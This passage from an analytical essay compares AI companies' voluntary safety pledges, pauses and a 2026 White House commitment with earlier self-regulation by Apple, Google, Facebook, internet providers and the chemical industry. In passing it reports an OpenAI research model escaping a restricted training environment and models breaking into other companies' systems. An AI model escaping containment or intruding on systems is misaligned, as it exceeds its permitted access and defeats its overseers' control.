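Berkowitz suggests that this may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congressional elections were 51 days away. Legislators were begging the House Speaker to keep them in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Maxwell and colleagues would expect companies to offer restraint in this situation.

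David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspected the opposite political motive. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. Both companies later paused some work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links a second pause at OpenAI to an internal research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. These pauses count against Sacks's suspicion, though neither was long.

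### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump hosted the AI industry's leaders at the White House, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

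In the one-page document, the companies promise internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promise to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, to admit outside evaluators, and to have an independent board committee review the results. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

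These accounts of the Joint Commitment do not suggest that anyone promised to slow down, although four of the signatories had endorsed a slower pace 17 days earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

In 2023 the companies promised to follow their pledges until regulations replaced them. The new Joint Commitment on Frontier AI refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Trump still opposed federal legislation. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called the commitment a start, while Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards an industry standard but said it left questions open.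 Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

In the experiments on environmental programmes, a modest programme reduced demand for a law most when the whole industry joined. The Joint Commitment is modest and includes most of the leading American developers, so Pascal's supporters might worry that it could calm the public and weaken the legislative threat that helped to produce it. So far the companies have done some of what they promised. OpenAI began a pilot with outside evaluators in November, but it had committed to something similar before the White House meeting.

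### Incident, law or reputation?

The break-in best explains what OpenAI did in August. The company fixed the weaknesses that the break-in had exposed, and it paused again after another escape in September. SB 53 did not cover the part of its work that had these weaknesses, Congress was only preparing a bill, and the White House preferred voluntary measures.

The expectation of law better explains what the companies did in September, when they made public statements shortly before an election and signed a document that required little of them. It can't be the whole explanation, because the incidents were also why legislators had become interested. If OpenAI's models had stayed in their test environment, there might have been no bill to forestall.

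Reputation is the hardest cause to isolate. Delangue's demands and the press coverage came before every decision OpenAI made in August, and the company would have had reason to answer its critics even without a safety problem. On the day the companies signed the Joint Commitment, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the attack. If that is right, the company knew of some of the danger but acted only once the public knew too. This supports reputation as the cause, although real damage can also persuade executives who dismissed warnings.

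The companies also had reason to fear existing law. Plaintiffs in a class action over the break-in accused OpenAI of violating a computer fraud law and argued that the models' autonomy was no defence. California sued too in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Such suits don't depend on a company's promises, so a company can't escape them by loosening its safety framework.

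### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Law can also make restraint harder. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter laboratories from working together on safety, even if they would win. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what was allowed. Until that year, companies could consult joint guidelines in which the two federal antitrust agencies accepted that competitors sometimes need to collaborate.

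The risk depends on the kind of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which didn't limit anyone's sales. But an agreement to stop training at a certain threshold would delay products that customers want to buy.

On 18 September 2026, six days after the endorsements of a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treated the executives' public statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. The subscribers would need to show that the companies made a deal, because companies may do the same thing independently. Four executives can publicly agree with an essay without making a deal.

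Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about anything a company can do alone. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause in August, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for a company that drops its own promise. It better explains why companies don't replace such promises with a joint one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

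A law that ordered every developer to pause would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other. The Joint Commitment doesn't do this. A president's presence at the signing may make a federal case less likely, but it doesn't stop customers from suing.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed a broader agreement, under which laboratories would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). These limits resemble the capability thresholds in existing frameworks, except that all the companies would share them. This would address the fear of pausing alone, which Anthropic had given as its reason for withdrawing its pause commitment.

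OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A common number would let companies compare models without relying on each other's judgement. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could stay under the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Tern would then have little reason to trust Petrel's promise, even if Petrel's published score was accurate.

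## The same question in other technology industries

AI companies usually face several pressures at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Companies in older technology industries have also made promises and dropped them, and in a few cases one cause was much stronger than the rest, though no case isolates a single cause completely. One of these cases suggests that too little competition can weaken a promise.

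### Apple's encryption in the UK

Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. It keeps the encryption keys for a user's backups, photos, notes and other files only on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the files even when a court orders it to. Apple tells customers that it has never built "a backdoor or master key" to any of its products and never will.

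The UK government has a legal power that conflicts with this. Under *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 253* (2016), a minister can order a telecommunications company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. The order, called a technical capability notice, can require the company to remove encryption it has applied, and can cover its activities abroad. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. *Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Section 255* (2016) requires the company to comply and to keep the notice's existence secret unless the minister permits disclosure. The government can go to court to enforce both duties.

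*PI Apple TCN Challenge*, by Privacy International, says the Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had been ordered to keep access to data stored by iCloud users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK and did not announce any new way into its encrypted files. Ten categories of these users' data now have only standard encryption, for which Apple holds the keys.

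| Date | What governments did | What Apple did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The UK reportedly demanded access to users' data worldwide | Withdrew the feature for new UK users and challenged the government before a tribunal |
| August 2025 | The US director of national intelligence announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand | Did not restore the feature |
| September and October 2025 | The UK reportedly replaced the first notice with one aimed at British users | Saw the tribunal dismiss its case because circumstances had changed |
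| July 2026 | The UK still refused to confirm that any notice existed | Brought a second case |
| November 2026 | The tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice | Still did not offer the feature to new UK users |

The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The contents of the notice remain secret. UK customers who had already turned the feature on still have it, because Apple can't turn it off for them. Apple says they will have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts, but it had set no deadline by 19 November, according to a MacRumors report cited in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

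This is unusually good evidence that a government's demand caused the change. Apple still offers the feature in France, where it has the same leaders, investors and main rivals as in the UK. If competition or doubts about the value of encryption had been the reason, Apple would have had little reason to withdraw the feature only in the UK. None of the AI cases allows such a close comparison.

Whether Apple gave in is less clear. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judged that the company appears to have effectively complied. This seems right for new British users, because Apple can once again read their backups and hand them over. But Apple did not give the UK the worldwide access that the first notice reportedly demanded, and it kept its promise never to build a backdoor, at least literally. Comparing only the wording of Apple's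 promises over time would show no erosion, even though millions of people lost the chance to use its strongest protection.

Apple had the US government's help against the British order, and most companies under threat have no such help. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the tribunal's judges, cite a Financial Times report from July 2025 in which a British official said that the issue was annoying the US vice-president and that the Home Office would "have to back down". By October, British sources were telling the newspaper that the US was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. American pressure seems to have narrowed the demand to British users without ending it. Anthropic could not expect similar help against the Pentagon, because its own government was threatening it.

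Next year's ruling will partly determine whether Apple's treatment counts as coercion, because a company is not entitled to ignore a lawful order. Apple argues that the act may not allow ministers to regulate the security services a company offers, and that the notice interferes too much with human rights. If Apple wins, the government threatened it without legal authority. But the ruling hardly affects the explanation for why Apple withdrew the feature, since the company had to treat the order as enforceable either way.

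Apple could also respond by withdrawing a product from one country. Anthropic tried something similar when it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but Hegseth threatened to cut it off from customers outside the military as well. An AI developer can leave a market only if the government making the demand doesn't punish it for leaving.

Apple states on its support page that it "can no longer offer" the feature but gives no reason. Without the leaks, outsiders might have blamed cost or lack of demand. No official is known to have threatened OpenAI, Meta or Google before they loosened their limits on military work, but this is weaker evidence that no threat was made than it would be if all government threats were public.

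### Google's censored search in China

China offered Google an inducement: access to an enormous market, provided that Google censored its own search results.

Until 2006 Google served Chinese users from abroad without censoring anything. *Testimony of Google Inc* (Schrage, 2006), presented to Congress, reports that Chinese internet providers filtered Google's traffic, so its site was unreachable about 10% of the time, and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of its Chinese rival Baidu. Baidu's share of the search market had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30%. Google could solve the problem only with servers inside China, which required a licence, and the licence required it to remove links to material that was illegal there.

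Google accepted these terms and launched Google.cn in January 2006. It softened them by telling users when it had removed results and by leaving its uncensored Chinese-language site running. It also kept its email and blogging services out of China. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* says it did this to avoid pressure to cooperate with the Chinese police.

Google could decline the licence, but China's filtering had already degraded its service, which made declining harder. This resembles the case in which a ministry blocks Tern's exports and then offers it a contract. On Zimmerman's view of coercive offers, it matters whether China degraded the service in order to make Google apply for a licence. That seems doubtful, since China required all internet providers to filter as part of its general censorship.

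Competition made the offer more attractive too. Schrage said that Google's "key competitors are already there" and that it would be disingenuous to pretend the company didn't care. The Chinese government asked for the censorship, but it is unclear whether Google would have agreed if Baidu had not been taking its users.

In 2006 Google also promised to reconsider if conditions got worse, and in 2010 it did. *A new approach to China* (Google, 2010) disclosed a cyberattack from China and said one of its main aims was to access the email accounts of human rights activists. Google said it had decided to stop censoring because of this attack, separate surveillance of activists' accounts and new limits on free speech online. In March, Google (2010) reported that Chinese officials had called self-censorship a "non-negotiable legal requirement", and it began sending users of Google.cn to an uncensored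 site in Hong Kong.

Google therefore restored its old rule while the offer was still open and Baidu was still competing with it, so neither inducement nor competition can explain the decision. The Intercept attributes the exit partly to public controversy in the United States, and notes that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, seemed particularly sensitive about censorship. Both explanations are plausible, but the attack also harmed Google directly and changed what it could expect from staying in China.

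Seven years later, Google began planning a return to China. Its censored search app, code-named Dragonfly, would have hidden banned websites and returned no results for some searches. China by then had more than 750 million internet users. Brin and his co-founder, Larry Page, had stepped back from running the company, and the new chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said publicly that he wanted Google to be in China. Chinese law had not become milder, and if anything the government was censoring more.

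The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018. Google's privacy staff learned from its reporting that the project's engineers had been studying searches from a Chinese website that Google owned, without the usual review. They confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data. According to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018), this stopped progress on Dragonfly, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other work. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" the project, according to a transcript of the exchange in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

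Staff protests may have helped stop Dragonfly, but Google also needed Beijing's approval, which a trade war between the United States and China had slowed. If approval was never coming, the project might have ended even without the protests.

The Chinese case is a good guide to contracts between AI companies and governments because in both, a government with a lot to offer asks a supplier to drop a particular restriction, and a less reluctant supplier is already available. The case also shows how much a restriction can depend on who runs the company. Brin's discomfort protected users in China only while he helped make the decision, and Anthropic's founders could likewise change their minds or leave.

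Google's defence of Google.cn also resembles the argument for keeping a careful company at the front of the AI race. Google expected to give Chinese users more information by operating in China than by staying out, and estimated that censorship would affect fewer than 2% of searches. It may have been right, but its presence did not lead the government to relax its demands, and by 2010 Google thought conditions had worsened.

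Google's exit from China is a poor guide to AI companies' commitments to pause development. Google could leave China and keep the rest of its business, whereas an AI company that stops developing new models puts its sales everywhere at risk. Google could also reverse its decision, but an AI company that releases a dangerous model may not be able to, particularly if people can download the model.

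### Facebook's privacy promises as its rivals disappeared

*The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (Srinivasan, 2019) argues that Facebook kept one of its promises while it had strong competitors and broke it once they had gone. If competition makes companies drop costly promises, we would expect the opposite, because a company with fewer rivals should find its promises easier to keep.

When Facebook started in 2004, MySpace was becoming the dominant social network. Both were free, so they could not compete on price. MySpace let anybody join, showed profiles to everyone by default, and had a terrible reputation with parents. Facebook admitted only people with a university email address and by default showed their profiles only to friends and classmates. In its privacy policy of about 950 words, Facebook stated that it "will not use cookies to collect private information from any user".

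Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer so that it can recognise the visitor later. A company can normally read its cookies only when the visitor's browser contacts its servers. But if other websites add the company's code to their pages, such as Facebook's Like button, the browser also contacts the company's servers when someone visits those pages. The company can then record what a person reads and buys across the web. Facebook was especially well placed to do this because it knew its users' real names.

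Srinivasan says that Facebook tried to go back on its promise in 2007 and again in 2010, and retreated both times. The first attempt was Beacon, a programme that reported users' purchases on other websites to their friends. In 2014 Facebook changed its policy so that it could use people's browsing on other sites to target advertising. By then it had more than a billion users and was publicly traded, and many of its competitors had closed. Srinivasan writes that Facebook finally did what "the previous competitive market had restrained it from doing", in a passage quoted by Bloomberg's *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Privacy*.

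The two failed attempts are the most useful part of this evidence because they suggest that Facebook wanted to track people all along. If so, it succeeded in 2014 because something that had stopped it earlier no longer did, not because its goals had changed.

Competition may not explain why Facebook backed down in 2007. The company faced a public outcry and might have backed down even if MySpace had not existed. By 2014 the number of rivals had changed, but so had Facebook's ownership. It had gone public in 2012, and its new shareholders wanted advertising revenue. Investor pressure would therefore also predict a change at about the same time.

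Competition for advertisers may also have pushed Facebook towards tracking its users. Users pay nothing for Facebook. It makes its money from advertisers, and it competed hard with Google for their business. Srinivasan reports estimates that the two companies took between 90% and 99% of the growth in American digital advertising. A company could weaken its privacy promises both because it faces weak competition for users and because it faces strong competition for advertisers.

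People also dispute how powerful Facebook was. Srinivasan calculates that it had more than 80% of the time Americans spent on social networks. But in November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the US government had not proved that Meta, as the company is now called, held a monopoly, largely because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The ruling concerned the market in 2025, so it doesn't refute Srinivasan's account of 2014. Still, if Facebook had weakened its privacy promises mainly because it had few rivals, the arrival of TikTok should have made those promises stronger again, and there is little sign that it did. Perhaps users had stopped expecting privacy, or cared more about videos.

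Even if Srinivasan is right, the finding is compatible with the claim that competition erodes pause commitments. In the game with Tern and Petrel, a company gained less by breaking its promise alone if customers then left it. Customers will leave only if they notice the broken promise, care about it and have somewhere to go. Facebook's early users met all these conditions. They could see who was able to read their profiles, and they could easily switch to MySpace. Once the alternatives disappeared, Facebook faced a much smaller penalty for breaking its promises.

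A promise to pause training mostly fails the first two conditions because it does little for customers. More competition should therefore strengthen promises that customers want for themselves, such as privacy, and weaken those that delay a product for everyone's benefit. By that reasoning, a merger of leading AI companies might make a pause easier but make promises about users' conversations less reliable.

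Srinivasan's account does not explain why AI companies loosened their commitments between 2024 and 2026, because they had plenty of rivals throughout. It may apply more directly in its other main claim, that Facebook used its privacy promises to win people's trust and dropped them once it no longer needed that trust. Some critics of Anthropic make a similar claim about its pause commitment, which helped it recruit employees.

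### Net neutrality pledges

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A provider breaks it by blocking or slowing particular websites, or by charging companies for faster delivery (paid prioritisation). The US rules have changed several times, so we can see what happens to providers' promises when a law becomes more likely and then less likely.

Comcast, the country's largest cable provider, promised on its website in 2014 that it did not prioritise internet traffic or create paid fast lanes. That January, a court had struck down much of the federal net neutrality regulation, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering new rules. The FCC adopted strict rules in 2015, but its new chairman announced a plan to repeal them on 26 April 2017. In *Comcast deleted net neutrality pledge the same day FCC announced repeal*, Brodkin (2017)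 compared archived copies of Comcast's website and found that the promise about fast lanes disappeared the same day. Comcast continued to promise that it would not block or slow lawful content.

The timing fits the theory that companies restrain themselves to keep stricter rules away. Comcast made the promise while the FCC was deciding how strict to be, and removed it when the FCC changed direction. Competition is a weak explanation, because many American households had only one or two fast providers and the change did not follow a move by a rival. AT&T, which had the same regulator, took a similar position at about the same time. In early 2018 it promised not to block or slow websites but argued that some uses, such as remote surgery, should be able to get priority.

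Comcast's lawyers may have had a second legal reason to remove the pledge, even if the company had no intention of selling fast lanes. Comcast told Brodkin that it had no such plans. While the FCC's rules were in force, the pledge added little to Comcast's legal duties. After the FCC repealed the rules, the pledge would have been one of the few things a regulator could enforce, because the Federal Trade Commission could still act against a provider that deceived its customers by breaking a public promise.

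The case is also mostly about wording, because American providers did not rush to sell fast lanes to websites after the repeal took effect in June 2018. They may have been waiting to see whether the rules would return, since California passed its own net neutrality law that year and a later FCC tried to restore the federal rules in 2024. A court stopped the FCC in January 2025.

For AI, this makes it more plausible that companies loosened some promises because they no longer expected a federal law. But internet providers had been bound by actual rules, which were repealed on a public schedule. Congress never passed a general AI safety law, so AI companies' expectations of one faded gradually, with no single date marking the change. Comcast's promise was also precise enough for a journalist to notice within months that it was gone, while many of the weakened commitments that Zhu found in AI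 safety frameworks were discovered only through a line-by-line comparison.

### A statistical test in the chemical industry

Single cases can't show how often companies keep voluntary promises. The chemical industry has allowed researchers to study this with thousands of factories.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of American chemical companies, even those with no connection to the plant, and stricter laws looked likely. In 1988 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices on pollution, accidents and relations with local communities. Every member had to sign up. But during the program's first decade, no outside inspector checked whether members followed these practices, and the association did not expel companies for ignoring them.

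King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 American plants owned by some 1,500 firms. US law required these plants to report their toxic chemical releases, whether or not their owners had joined. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and part of the industry. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

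Comparing rates of improvement matters because members and non-members differed from the start. If a member's plant cuts its emissions from 120 units to 108 while a non-member's plant goes from 100 to 85, the trade association can truthfully advertise a 10% reduction. That reduction is no evidence that the programme helped, because the non-member's plant cut its emissions by 15%.

King and Lenox similarly found that firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members improved no faster than other firms, and by some measures they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

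A study with this design can't fully rule out that members would have done even worse outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, and accounts for firms choosing whether to join. Their result was less favourable to the programme, with plants whose owners took part releasing about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not.

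*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, reached a very different result for accidents. It estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by roughly two-thirds, so Responsible Care was not only for show. One possible reason for the difference is that firms seem to have kept the part of the promise that also protected them. An explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and gets into the news, while a slow leak of chemicals into the air does little harm to the company.

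*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes. Programmes tended to attract cleaner firms when the association was prepared to expel members that broke the rules. The chemical association later required its members to get independent certification, so the results from the 1990s may not describe Responsible Care today.

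The AI industry's joint pledges resemble the early version of Responsible Care because nobody enforces them. The results on accidents and pollution also suggest that AI companies are most likely to keep promises to prevent harms that are quickly traced to them. A model that breaks into another company's systems embarrasses its developer within days, and OpenAI tightened its security after that happened. But a developer may never face any traceable trouble if its model makes it slightly easier for strangers to build a weapon.

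The comparison with AI has limits, because a chemical plant's emissions can be measured, but nobody can yet measure how much a safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Many chemical firms also did not belong to Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Almost every leading AI developer has signed at least one pledge, and there are too few developers for this kind of statistical analysis. King and Lenox could do their study only because a law required all plants, members or not, to report the same figures every year. AI companies mostly choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so researchers lack the comparable data they would need to repeat the study.
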